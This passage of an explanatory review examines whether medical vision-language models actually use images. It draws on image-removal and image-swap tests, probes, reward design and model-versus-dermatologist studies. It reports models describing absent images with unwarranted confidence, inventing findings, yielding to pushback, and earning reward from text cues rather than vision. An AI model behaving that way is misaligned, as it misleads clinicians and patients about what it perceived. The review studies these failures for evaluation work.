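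A team that adapts a model therefore has to repeat the work for each new base model or fall behind. This is practical for a narrow task. Training took about a day on a handful of processors for the endoscopy models and 20 minutes on one processor for Lynch's classifier. Broad medical pretraining takes far more computing and, judging by the matched pairs, is less likely to be worth it. The labelled images remain useful after the models trained on them are outdated. A hospital that keeps a few hundred of its own confirmed cases out of all training can use them to check whether each new general model outperforms the specialised one it already runs.

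## How much the answer depends on the image

A model can score well on a hospital's own confirmed cases while making little use of the images, if the text of the questions reveals enough about the answers. The patient most at risk is one whose history suggests something harmless but whose photograph shows a melanoma. A model that answers mainly from the text will miss that melanoma, and its average accuracy will not show this weakness.

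### An encoder that beats the whole model

Wang and colleagues looked for this problem in the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma after a zero-shot comparison with its own image encoder, MedSigLIP. Given the same images and disease names, the encoder alone was more accurate on all four datasets, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. Two of the four are shown here.

| | Fitzpatrick17k (20 diseases) | PAD-UFES-20 (6 diseases) |
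|---|---|---|
| Full MedGemma | 16.7% | 46.9% |
| Its encoder alone | 28.4% | 55.4% |
| Full MedGemma, labelled pictures in the prompt | 20.7% | 49.6% |
| Probe on the encoder, eight labelled pictures per disease | 38.4% | 53.3% |

The full model contains this encoder, so its features hold information that could separate these diseases, but that information doesn't affect the answer. Adding labelled pictures to the prompt recovered only part of the loss. The problem probably extends beyond skin. On eight types of blood cell, the full model was right 26.8% of the time and an eight-picture probe was right 86.3% of the time, although only the probe had labels to learn from.

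### Descriptions, masks and attention

Wang and colleagues proposed three causes: MedGemma had trained on too few images of some diseases, its language model relied too little on the image, and training had prepared the encoder and the language model for different tasks.

MedGemma called nearly every case of lupus erythematosus a basal cell carcinoma, although it could describe lupus in detail when asked, so they suspected a shortage of training pictures. They therefore added a short description of each disease's appearance to the list of options. The description of vitiligo, for instance, mentioned sharply bordered, milky white patches. To check that a longer prompt was not enough by itself, they also tried general dermatology text of the same length, and descriptions shuffled among the diseases.

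| Text added to each disease name | Fitzpatrick17k | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 46.2% |
| Its own description | 24.0% | 52.2% |
| General text of the same length | 16.7% | 36.4% |
| Another disease's description | 12.7% | 15.6% |

Only the correct descriptions helped. Shuffled ones lowered accuracy on PAD-UFES-20 to about the level of guessing among six diseases, so MedGemma evidently relied heavily on the descriptions. But this does not show that a shortage of training pictures caused the gap between the encoder and the full model. Google had trained MedGemma on PAD-UFES-20, and the encoder still led by 8.5 points there.

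The team covered the lesion in 200 images to test how much MedGemma relied on the image. The model still gave a diagnosis in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma. Its explanation for one covered image was much the same as those it gave for an uncovered melanoma and for a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease. The explanation for the sarcoidosis included a description of a "pearly or waxy" lesion, which the image did not show. The same stock phrase for basal cell carcinoma appeared in Google's own example of MedGemma's use.

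The masking test was somewhat unfair, because the printed prompt asked for the most likely condition from a list and did not offer "cannot tell" as an option. A second prompt also lacked that option but told MedGemma to describe the lesion's location, type, border, colour and texture before choosing, and the model then declined to diagnose 72% of the masked pictures. It could therefore detect that the lesion was missing, although its answers to the direct question did not show this. A complete test would also count how often the model declines under the longer prompt when the lesion is visible.

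The team also measured attention, the weights that each layer gives to earlier tokens when the language model produces a new one. The image's share is

(sum of the weights on image tokens) / (sum of all weights)

averaged over the layers and over every token of the answer. On Fitzpatrick17k, the share was 2.85% with the direct question and 3.98% when MedGemma had to describe the lesion first. Five other kinds of medical dataset showed similar relative increases, of 30% to 40%.

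Attention weights do not prove how much an answer depends on the image. A token with a small weight can still change the answer if it carries a strong signal. Early layers can also copy information from the image tokens into the text tokens, where later layers can use it without giving the image any weight. The average also includes attention during the description itself. Producing words such as "red" and "scaly" probably draws on the image, so a prompt that asks for them may raise the average even if the diagnosis depends on the image no more than before. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that showing a causal role for the image would take further controlled experiments.

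The idea that the encoder and the language model suit different jobs has the weakest support. Because an encoder learns to tell things apart while a language model learns to write, MedGemma might describe lesions well but name them badly. As evidence, the team had MedGemma describe 100 pictures and then grade its own descriptions on five properties. Most grades were four or five out of five. But if the model gets a border wrong in a description, it may make the same mistake when grading, so the grades could reflect consistency more than accuracy. Grades from dermatologists would have been much better evidence.

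### What a better prompt recovers

Each suspected cause led to a remedy that leaves MedGemma's weights unchanged. The first adds the disease descriptions to the prompt. Another, "describe then decide", has the model describe the image before it gives a diagnosis. Once the answer contains "flat, white, sharp border", the language model can compare those words with what it learned about vitiligo. A mistake in the description also carries over to the diagnosis. The last remedy is the five-disease shortlist from the encoder's probe.

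| Method | Labelled pictures needed | Fitzpatrick17k | PAD-UFES-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | None | 16.7% | 46.2% |
| Disease descriptions | None | 24.0% | 52.2% |
| Describe then decide | None | 24.8% | 62.3% |
| Encoder's shortlist | Eight per disease | 28.3% | 75.2% |
| All three | Eight per disease | 41.0% | 84.7% |
| Encoder's probe alone | Eight per disease | 38.4% | 53.3% |

The two remedies that need no labels take little effort and are clearly worth trying. The case for the full combination is less clear. On Fitzpatrick17k it beat the probe alone by only 2.5 points, so the encoder could have provided most of its accuracy without any language model. On PAD-UFES-20 it beat the probe by 31 points, but MedGemma had trained on that collection. The 28.3% for the shortlist on Fitzpatrick17k is the lower of the paper's two figures.

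Describing the image first also raised accuracy for three other VLMs on two datasets each. On one set of skin lesions, the gain ranged from 0.5 points for InternVL3 (from 5.7% to 6.2%) to 17.6 points for biomed-Qwen, the smallest and largest gains across both datasets. A prompt can bring out visual information that a model already has, but the gain varies too widely to assume that an untested model would benefit.

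### Answers about missing pictures

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about images, such as one asking what type of skin lesion is shown, and sent them to commercial models with no image attached. On average, every model described details of the absent image without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time, which the team calls the mirage effect. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

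In another test, they asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a mole in a photograph that did not exist. Melanoma was among its most frequent diagnoses. The prompt falsely stated that one image was attached, which makes the result less surprising, but software could easily send the same statement after a failed upload. The companies' chat websites flagged missing pictures more often than the same models did when programmers called them directly, but adding a line that gave the number of attachments removed that protection.

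The team then measured how much accuracy survives on standard tests when the pictures are gone. Their mirage score is

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of 1,042 microscopy questions correctly with the images. Without them it answered 43.8% (456 questions) correctly, or 71% of its accuracy with them. Across six benchmarks, three of them medical, four leading models of 2025 kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images. This share tended to be highest on the medical benchmarks.

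The mirage score makes no allowance for guessing. If every microscopy question had five options, blind guessing would get 20% right, and the share of above-chance accuracy that survived would be

(43.8 − 20) / (61.5 − 20) = 57%

The distortion is larger for yes-or-no questions. A model that scores 80% with images and 50% by guessing at random without them has a mirage score of 50/80 = 63%, although it has learned nothing from the text. For one model, Gemini 3 Pro, the published counts also fit the headline figure poorly. Its correct answers without images imply scores of only 47% to 55% on three of the benchmarks. To average 70%, it would have needed about 90% on the other three, so the counts may come from a different run. The effect is still substantial after these corrections, but "70 to 80%" overstates how much of the models' performance comes from the text.

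Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion weights and no image encoder on 100,000 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading VLMs in the comparison, and it beat the radiologists by more than ten points on average. It had learned which kinds of answer the test's makers tend to mark as correct. The radiologists had not studied 100,000 example questions, so the comparison is a poor measure of their skill. But because a model can score this well without seeing the images, a high score on this test is not evidence that it can read X-rays.

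Asadi and colleagues propose deleting every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. Only about a quarter of the questions survived in each of three benchmarks, and GPT-5.1's accuracy on the microscopy set fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below the 20% expected from guessing, because the deletion itself biases the result. It removes every question that a model gets right from the wording, but keeps those where the wording makes all the models choose a wrong answer. It also removes questions by luck, since three models guessing independently among five options would eliminate 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of them. The team therefore recommends the cleaned sets only for ranking the models used in the cleaning.

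### Why a missing picture proves less than it seems

Doctors also use context. Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026), in *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, sorted 286 illustrated questions from Polish specialist exams by what is needed to answer them. They judged that 49.0% depend mainly on the picture, 45.8% need both picture and text, and 5.2% need only the text. So a model that relies heavily on the patient's history is often doing what the exam requires. But the models in this study got more useful information from the question than from the picture. They also beat chance when given only the answer options, and sensible use of clinical context cannot explain that result.

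A model that can answer correctly without an image may still use the image when it has one. Suppose a patient's history makes eczema nine times as likely as psoriasis, and the photograph shows a pattern three times as common in psoriasis as in eczema. Combining the two gives odds of 9 × 1/3 = 3 to 1 in favour of eczema. The photograph has cut the odds by two-thirds, but the answer is eczema with or without it.

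A large fall in accuracy can also mislead. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, replaced the pictures in 60 Italian exam questions with blank ones. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points for Gemini 2.0, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 for GPT-5-mini and 27.9 for GPT-4o. The team treats GPT-4o's drop as the best evidence of reliance on images, but also reports that it happened largely because the model refused to answer. Refusing was the right response and shows that GPT-4o detected the blank picture, but it is little evidence of how well the model reads a real one. On a question about a rough, brown, growing lesion in a 73-year-old man, GPT-4o did answer without the picture, and correctly named seborrheic keratosis. The text gave the lesion's size, margins and texture and mentioned several similar lesions, so a dermatologist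 might also have made the diagnosis without the picture.

### Swapping one patient for another

A better test swaps the image for another patient's. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, did this with yes-or-no questions such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. They recorded each model's answer to the original X-ray, then repeated the question with an X-ray from another patient who had the same label for that finding, and with one from a patient who had the opposite label. A model that reads the finding from the image should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

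For the answers that were originally correct, let K be the percentage kept after the same-label swap and F the percentage changed after the opposite-label swap. The team's measure is

premium = F − (100 − K)

The premium subtracts the answer changes that any new picture would cause. MedGemma 1.5 kept 76.1% and changed 53.5%, so its premium is 53.5 − (100 − 76.1) = 29.6. A model that answers from the question alone never changes its answer and gets 0.

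| System | Kept, same label | Changed, opposite label | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (26B) | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 (4B) | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (32B) | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| Mistral Small 4 (119B) | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med (7B) | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Image-only classifier | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the X-ray. Swapping the X-ray changed Mistral's answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed, so the changes had little to do with the finding. The other three VLMs clearly used the image, but when the new X-ray reversed the correct answer, each still repeated about half of the answers it had originally gotten right.

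An answer can stay the same even when a model uses the image, so these three did not necessarily ignore it half the time. The image-only classifier, a set of linear probes on a frozen encoder, has no language model to process the question's wording, yet it kept about 40% of its answers. Some of those are misreadings, and some come from a tendency to favour "yes" or "no" for a particular finding. The VLMs must make the same kinds of error, so their unchanged answers reflect both poor reading of the image and habits learned from text. The effect of the swaps also varied between findings, which an overall score hides. The four systems that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material). For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%.

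Two language models answered the questions without any image, as controls. One of them, a version of MedGemma, scored 55.3% on all 2,548 questions, ahead of LLaVA-Med and Mistral. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions for which the finding was always present, because it usually answered "yes". But its balanced accuracy on questions about findings was 49.4%, no better than chance. On the questions that needed the X-ray, Gemma 4's balanced accuracy was 10.4 points higher than this MedGemma model's. That gap is a better estimate of how much the image contributed than Gemma 4's overall score of 68.8%.

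Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every X-ray with one photograph of a cat. The three VLMs that used the image then answered "no" whenever they answered, so their accuracy equalled the share of answered questions whose correct answer was "no". A score from a removal test can likewise depend on a model's default answer and how often that answer is correct.

The results of masking part of the X-ray were harder to interpret. Blacking out the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding changed 17.5% to 33.5% of these three models' correct answers, while blacking out a rectangle of the same size in a comparable position elsewhere changed 9.6% to 15.3%. For Qwen3-VL, the difference was only about four points. But two radiologists who read 100 of the masked X-rays also kept most of their correct answers, changing 38.4% and 13.3% of them. Blacking out the marked box often left some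 of the evidence visible, so a model that gives the same answer after masking may still be using the image.

The study used small images (224 by 224 pixels), only open models, and labels that software had extracted from radiology reports. The replacement patients also differed in more than the finding. Some, for example, had pacemakers or tubes, which tend to accompany certain diseases. When the team restricted the test to X-rays taken from the same direction, the premiums of the four image-using systems ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, compared with 22.7 to 41.8 on all the questions. The systems may therefore have relied partly on the type of X-ray rather than the finding. Every system kept its classification, including on a second collection from another hospital.

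### Explanations, confidence and doubt

A doctor using a VLM usually can't test it by substituting another patient, so the model's explanation is an obvious place to look for signs that it used the picture. Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues found that explanations for blank pictures often contained detailed findings. GPT-5-mini reported a slow heartbeat when the heart tracing was missing. Gemini 2.0 described bright and dark fluid when brain scans were missing, and these invented findings led to the wrong answer. Sometimes a model gave the same answer for a real and a blank picture but supported it with contradictory descriptions, which suggests that it produced the findings to fit the answer.

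Stated confidence is no better a guide to whether an answer depends on the image. In the chest X-ray study, Qwen3-VL gave an average probability of 82.3% to correct answers that changed when the marked area was hidden, and 93.5% to correct answers that stayed the same. The other systems that used the image showed the same pattern. A doctor who trusted only the most confident answers would, if anything, be choosing those that depended less on the marked finding.

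*Conviction Without Evidence* (Felizzi, Causio and colleagues, 2026) tested two further signals on the same 60 Italian questions. This time the instructions explicitly allowed the model to decline. Its responses noted that the picture was blank on 35 questions but still gave an answer to 29 of them, so the lack of a "cannot tell" option does not fully explain such behaviour. The team then challenged each answer to see whether the model kept more of its answers when it had the real picture. Asking "are you sure?" overturned 62.5% of answers given with the picture and 51.8% of those given without it. Claiming that three specialists disagreed overturned 94.4% and 98.1%, respectively. Neither challenge identified the answers that had no visual basis, and both did harm. Among questions that the model had reliably answered correctly, 99 of the 100 answers that had changed by the end were wrong.

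Researchers with access to a model's internal numbers may eventually do better. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that mirages have two sources. A model may answer from text habits alone, or it may build internal features for an absent image and reason from them. If so, removing clues from the wording of test questions would address only the text habits. The team fitted linear probes to two open models to identify responses that closely matched what the model wrote without the image. On pairs of near-identical radiology questions, the probes were right 72% to 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so the models' internal states differ between responses that match and those that don't. But a response can also match because the image confirmed what the text suggested, so a match does not establish that the model ignored the image.

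### Rewarding answers that change

If training rewards only correct answers, a model can earn more reward by guessing better from the text. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on medical pictures and questions. Its accuracy was 2.3 points higher than the original model's with images, at 58.8%, and 20 points higher without them, at 54.8%. Some of the gain without images may come from declining fewer questions, but little of what the model learned seems to have been visual.

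Zafar and colleagues therefore added a reward for changing the answer when the picture changes:

r = r_acc + 0.5 · D

Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. D is 1 if the model's answer to the same question changes when a similar picture replaces the original, and 0 otherwise. The replacement is the picture whose CLIP features are closest to the original's, among those with a different recorded answer. The reward is 1.5 for a correct answer that changes with the picture, 1 for a correct answer that stays the same, 0.5 for a wrong answer that changes, and 0 for a wrong answer that stays the same.

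The resulting model, CORAL, scored 63.3% on 400 questions, against 56.5% for the original Qwen. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 12.5 points. The share of questions the model got wrong with the real picture but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%. But the share on which it gave the same answer to both pictures rose from 52% to 70%, although the training was meant to lower it. Zafar and colleagues report this and describe the method as incomplete. They also disclose overlap between the training and testing benchmarks, which may account for part of the gain.

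The choice of replacement pictures may be one reason for the mixed result. The rule compares the two pictures' recorded answers, which may belong to different questions. If the original question is whether a tumour is present and the replacement's recorded answer is about the type of scan, the correct answer to the original question may be the same for both pictures. The reward then favours changing a correct answer. Some pairs had a CLIP similarity of 1.00, which suggests that a few replacements were copies of the original picture with a different question. Pairs in which an expert has confirmed that the same question has different answers would give a cleaner signal, but they would cost far more to collect.

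### Building a fair test

The same kind of pair is the best basis for a test. For skin, the pictures could come from a biopsy-confirmed collection such as DDI. The tester writes one short history, for example a dark spot on the back of a 50-year-old that has been there for a year, and uses it with a picture of a melanoma and again with a picture of a harmless mole. The history has to be plausible for both and favour neither, or a careful reader could rightly give the same answer each time. A model that ignores the picture then gets half the answers right on average. If a pair counts only when both answers are correct, a model that always gives the same answer scores 0 and one that guesses at random scores about 25%.

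The two pictures should match in body site, skin tone, type of camera and magnification, and neither should contain a ruler or ink mark that the other lacks. Otherwise the model can answer from these differences instead of the lesion. The pictures and questions should also stay private so that models can't train on them. Asadi and colleagues found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which suggests that the model had learned something about the benchmarks in training.

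The prompt should allow the model to say that it cannot tell, and some pictures should be blank, masked or too blurred to read. The tester can then count refusals separately from wrong answers, both where the model should refuse and where it should not. Counting a refusal as a wrong answer, as in the Italian test of GPT-4o, makes caution look like a loss of skill.

Two reference systems make the result easier to interpret. A language model without the images shows how well the questions can be answered from their wording alone, and a probe on the VLM's own encoder shows how well they can be answered from its image features. If the probe does well and the full model does badly, as with MedGemma, better prompts or a different way of connecting the encoder to the language model may help. If both do badly, the encoder probably needs better training or larger input images.

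The tester can also keep the photograph the same and change the history. If a scaly patch could be eczema or a fungal infection, adding that a steroid cream made it worse should shift the diagnosis towards infection. A model whose answer never changes may still be interpreting the photograph well, but it is not using the history.

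## What expert readers add and how models compare with them

A dermatologist who examines a suspicious mole recognises patterns from thousands of earlier cases and looks for particular signs. They also compare the mole with the patient's others, ask how long it has been there, feel it, and decide whether to remove it. A model trained on single photographs can learn the patterns and signs, but the other steps require information or actions that a single photograph cannot provide.

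### How experts read an image

Most research on visual expertise in medicine comes from radiology. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* reports that experienced radiologists need only a split second to sense that a chest X-ray is abnormal. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* gives the usual explanation. The expert first compares the whole image with stored knowledge of how normal and abnormal images look. Any deviation draws the eyes to a particular spot, which the expert examines closely and checks against the same knowledge. This search takes seconds to minutes.

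*The Holistic Processing Account of Visual Expertise in Medical Image Perception* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2017) reviews evidence that the skill is specific to the kind of image the expert trained on. Radiologists in the chest X-ray study also did worse when the X-rays were upside down, even with more time to look. The first impression helped with whole X-rays but hardly at all with isolated nodules. If the same holds for skin, which is a guess, the first impression should help a dermatologist more when looking over a patient's whole back than when studying a close-up of one mole.

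People can pick up some of this skill quickly. In *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning*, 20 people with no medical background received brief training on microscope images of tissue. They could then tell abnormal tissue from normal at better than chance after seeing it for half a second. Experts see tens of thousands of images in their careers, but PanDerm trained on more than two million, so the number of examples alone gives doctors no advantage.

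Experts also use explicit criteria. The seven-point checklist for dermoscopic images, in its original form, gives two points each for an atypical pigment network, a blue-white veil and an atypical pattern of blood vessels. It gives one point each for irregular streaks, irregular pigmentation, irregular dots or globules, and signs that part of the lesion has regressed. A total of three or more, as from an atypical network with irregular dots, suggests melanoma. Several skin models have learned these signs from labelled pictures. In HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, Luc Thomas, a French dermatology professor, recalls that students ask him why they should still memorise such rules, with all their exceptions, when software can apply them.

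### What the picture leaves out

The table sorts the parts of a dermatologist's expertise by what a model would need in order to match them.

| Part of the expertise | What a model would need |
|---|---|
| Recognising patterns, applying checklists | Single pictures with reliable labels |
| Noticing that one mole differs from the patient's others | Pictures of all the patient's moles |
| Noticing change | An earlier picture of the same mole |
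| Using symptoms, duration and past treatment | The patient's history |
| Allowing for how common each disease is | Case counts from the clinic concerned |
| Judging firmness and depth | Someone to touch the lesion |
| Deciding whether to biopsy, wait or ask more | Authority to act, and records of what followed |

Comparison with other moles is a good example of a skill that becomes learnable once the model has the right input. Dermatologists call a mole that looks unlike its neighbours an "ugly duckling". Yan and colleagues built this idea into a screening system that uses PanDerm's features and photographs of the whole body. For mole *i*, the system computes

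dᵢ = ‖fᵢ − f̄‖

where fᵢ is the mole's list of features and f̄ is the average list for all of that patient's moles. It then looks for outliers among the distances. Under the usual rule, if the middle half of a patient's distances lay between 2 and 4, any mole beyond 4 + 1.5 × (4 − 2) = 7 would count as one. The system also includes a risk classifier and measurements of each mole's size, colour and shape. In 80 test patients it reached a sensitivity of 89.3%, which fits 25 of the 28 known malignant lesions. It recommended 3,498 lesions for closer examination, while the staff who had originally screened the patients recommended 8,913.

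Knowing how common a disease is can be just as important. Suppose melanomas made up half of a classifier's training pictures but are only 5% of the suspicious moles at a clinic. If melanomas and moles look the same in both places, the right correction is

odds in the clinic = model's odds × (clinic's odds of melanoma / training set's odds of melanoma)

For a mole that the model scores at 90%, this gives odds of 9 × (1/19) / 1 = 9/19, or a probability of 32%. A dermatologist who has worked at the clinic for years makes a rough version of this adjustment out of habit.

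Some diseases, such as autoimmune blistering diseases of the mouth, cannot be diagnosed by appearance alone. Diagnosis also requires the patient's history, a biopsy and a test that shows where antibodies have settled in the tissue. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark* compared Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on these diseases. Both models received only photographs and clinical information, while the researchers used the tissue results to establish the correct answers. Claude did better, but a doctor with the same material would normally have ordered the tissue tests before making a diagnosis.

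### One picture, two histories

Suppose two patients each have a slightly irregular brown mole, their dermoscopic pictures are identical, and 5% of moles with that appearance are melanomas. A model that receives only the picture has to give both patients the same probability, and the best estimate it can give is 5%. More training pictures would not improve that estimate, because the picture doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two patients apart.

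The clinic's records hold a picture of each mole from three months earlier. One mole has grown since then and the other has not. Suppose that 60% of melanomas with this appearance change visibly in three months, and 10% of harmless moles do. The odds for the mole that grew are then

(1/19) × (0.60/0.10) = 6/19

which is a probability of 24%. For the unchanged mole, the odds are (1/19) × (0.40/0.90), or a probability of 2.3%. The same picture now supports a diagnosis of possible melanoma in one patient and an ordinary mole in the other.

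Even so, "harmless mole" is still the more likely diagnosis for both patients. The doctor should remove a mole when the expected harm of leaving it exceeds the expected harm of cutting it out:

pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L)

Here *p* is the probability of melanoma, *L* is the harm of leaving a melanoma in place, and *C* is the harm of an unnecessary removal. If *L* is nine times *C*, the threshold is 10%, so the doctor removes the growing mole and leaves the other. Without the earlier pictures, both moles would be at 5%, and the sensible choice would be to photograph them again in three months. Yan and colleagues describe such monitoring as widely accepted for suspicious moles. A doctor who judged *L* to be 30 times *C* would have a threshold of 3.2% and remove both moles immediately.

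A test of diagnoses alone can miss part of what an expert does. In *Diagnostic performance of generative pretrained transformer -4 with vision technology* (Block, Powers and colleagues, 2024), five dermatologists diagnosed 125 lesions from pictures and chose between biopsy and monitoring. On average, each dermatologist judged 47 lesions most likely benign but would still have biopsied 12 of them. In an Austrian-Australian study summarised by Gesund.at (2023), two algorithms in smartphone apps did well at diagnosing skin cancer, but doctors were clearly better at deciding on treatment.

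### 652 doctors and 1,117 lesions

Thomas thought most earlier comparisons of doctors and software were unfair to the doctors because they bore little resemblance to a consultation. In many, the only task was to tell melanomas from moles. He and Julien Anriot led a study that instead used an existing examination for doctors, which included other cancers, benign growths and rare tumours such as Merkel cell carcinoma. Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026) report the results for 652 physicians and three AI models in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*.

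*Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) compares physicians with models on an examination drawn from 1,117 cases. Each case has at least one ordinary photograph, a dermoscopic image, and details of the patient and the lesion's history. In each round, a physician received 100 cases, drawn at random in fixed proportions, and assigned each lesion to one of nine categories. Some physicians took the test more than once, which gave 1,092 rounds in all. The models were an older classifier and two versions of PanDerm, one that used only the dermoscopic image and one that also used the photographs and patient details.

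| Reader | Right category |
|---|---|
| Older classifier | 56.7% |
| Physicians, less than 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| PanDerm, all inputs | 66.3% |
| Physicians, "less than 3 years" | 68.2% |
| PanDerm, dermoscopic image only | 72.2% |
| Physicians, more than 10 years | 74.2% |

The group that scored 68.2% must exclude beginners, despite its label, because the average for all physicians is lower. PanDerm's image-only version scored 4.0 points higher than this group and performed about as well as physicians with three to ten years' experience.

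Experts scored 15 points higher than beginners, which is good evidence that experience with dermoscopy matters, although people who stay in the field for ten years may also have been more able or more interested from the start. Experts outscored PanDerm by only two lesions in every hundred on average. Their scores had a standard deviation of 5.7 points, so if the scores followed a bell curve, about 36% of expert rounds fell below PanDerm's average. Part of that spread comes from chance differences in the 100 cases each expert received.

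Several of PanDerm's developers co-wrote the study, so poor setup is probably not why PanDerm did worse than the experts. But PanDerm is an image model that writes no text, so the study measures how well image features support a diagnosis. A VLM may use its features less well, as MedGemma did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

The most surprising result is that PanDerm lost 5.9 points when it was also given the photographs and patient histories that physicians had. The researchers assume that this information helped the physicians. McNulty quotes them as saying that PanDerm probably did worse because it had trained on close-up photographs, while the examination used more distant and complicated ones. Since the photographs and histories were added together, the histories could also have caused the drop. The researchers also noticed that many of the cancers both versions missed were on the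 palms, soles or nails, where melanomas are rare in public training sets.

*Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Dermatology Times, 2026) points out that the physicians were mostly French and the patients mostly of European ancestry, with few dark-skinned patients. The cases also included more rare and atypical lesions than a clinic would see in a normal week. The examination is therefore a good test of performance across a wide range of lesions, but its percentages are not estimates of everyday accuracy.

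### Benign or malignant, and which disease

Anriot and colleagues also scored whether each reader correctly classified lesions as benign or malignant. PanDerm's image-only version outperformed the physicians, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 against 0.65. LaGrego gives the model's specificity as 94%, compared with 65% for physicians.

The two results are compatible because a reader can be right about the danger and wrong about the disease. If PanDerm classifies a melanoma as a basal cell carcinoma, it gets the benign-or-malignant question right and the nine-way question wrong. As long as each category is wholly benign or wholly malignant,

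share named correctly = (share on the right side) × (share of those given the right name)

If half the lesions were malignant, PanDerm would have classified 82% correctly as benign or malignant and named the right disease for 88% of those, giving an overall score of 72% (0.82 × 0.88 = 0.72). A hypothetical expert who classified only 78% correctly but named the right disease for 95% of those would score 74%. Any expert who is worse than PanDerm at separating benign from malignant lesions but names more diseases correctly overall must confuse similar diseases less often.

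PanDerm's lead in telling benign from malignant lesions came largely from correctly identifying the benign ones. Its specificity was 94% and its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 82%, so its sensitivity must have been about 70% (2 × 82 − 94). It missed roughly three cancers in ten, though its AUC of 0.91 suggests that a lower threshold would catch more of them without too many extra false alarms. Experts with more than ten years' experience had the highest sensitivity of any group, which is consistent with doctors' reluctance to send home a patient who has cancer.

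However, the size of PanDerm's lead is doubtful. The same calculation gives the average physician a sensitivity of 2 × 65 − 65 = 65%, which is lower than PanDerm's, although both Dermatology Times and McNulty describe physicians as trading specificity for sensitivity. Physicians also named the correct disease 65.9% of the time. Anyone who names the disease correctly has also classified it correctly as benign or malignant, so physicians should have got that classification right more than 65.9% of the time. Yet a sensitivity and specificity of 65% mean that they got it right only 65% of the time. The benign-or-malignant figures for physicians probably came from a separate question or a different way of pooling answers, and may not be comparable with PanDerm's.

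### PanDerm in its developers' own tests

PanDerm had looked much stronger a year earlier, when its developers compared it with clinicians in three reader studies.

| Task | PanDerm | Clinicians without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas recognised from the first picture in a series | 77.5% | 32.6% |
| Seven kinds of lesion in dermoscopic images, accuracy | 81% | 69% |
| 128 conditions in clinical photographs, score from 1 to 4 | 3.6 | 2.83 |

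For the melanoma study, Yan and colleagues used 179 series of dermoscopic pictures from one private clinic, 89 of melanomas and 90 of benign lesions. Seven dermatologists and five trainees viewed each series in order and judged after each picture whether the lesion was benign or malignant. PanDerm called 69 of the 89 melanomas malignant at the first picture, compared with 29 for the clinicians.

That large gap overstates PanDerm's advantage. It measures only sensitivity, and the difference in overall accuracy, which also counts false alarms, was much smaller, at 10.2%. Some clinicians may have been waiting for the next picture, which is the purpose of monitoring. Pathologists examined each lesion only after its removal, sometimes years after the first picture, so a few of the "missed" melanomas may not yet have been melanomas when photographed. Yan and colleagues had also fine-tuned PanDerm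 on other series from the same clinic, which probably helped it.

The seven-lesion study gave PanDerm a similar advantage, because its training and test pictures came from the same public challenge. The 41 clinicians were users of a teaching website, and their skill varied widely. In the study of 128 conditions, 17 of the 37 readers had no specialist training in dermatology, and all 37 worked from photographs without a patient history. That study's scale runs from 1 for a potentially dangerous mistake to 4 for an exact match, so the average scores do not show how often the readers or the model made a dangerous mistake.

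*DermINO* (2025) describes another skin model, which scored 94.87% on one set of images in its developers' own test. On the same images, 23 dermatology image specialists averaged 81.38%, and only one beat the model. It needed about 100 training images from the task to overtake them. The specialists had three years' experience on average, and PanDerm also performed at least as well as doctors of that experience in the French examination. The choice of doctors therefore explains part of why some models "beat dermatologists" and others lose to experts. Training on images like those in the test probably explains much of the rest.

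Studies that recruit patients first and test afterwards avoid some of these problems. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 such studies, with more than 2,500 patients. Dermatologists had a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2% for melanoma, and AI classifiers had 80.9% and 75.6%. The comparison is uncertain because the confidence interval for the classifiers' sensitivity runs from 64% to 95%, and the averages for the two groups come partly from different studies. In most of the studies a doctor had already picked out the suspicious lesions, so the classifiers did not have to find them. Many also asked only whether a lesion was a melanoma, so the classifiers did not have to name the diagnosis, the task on which experts did best in the French study.

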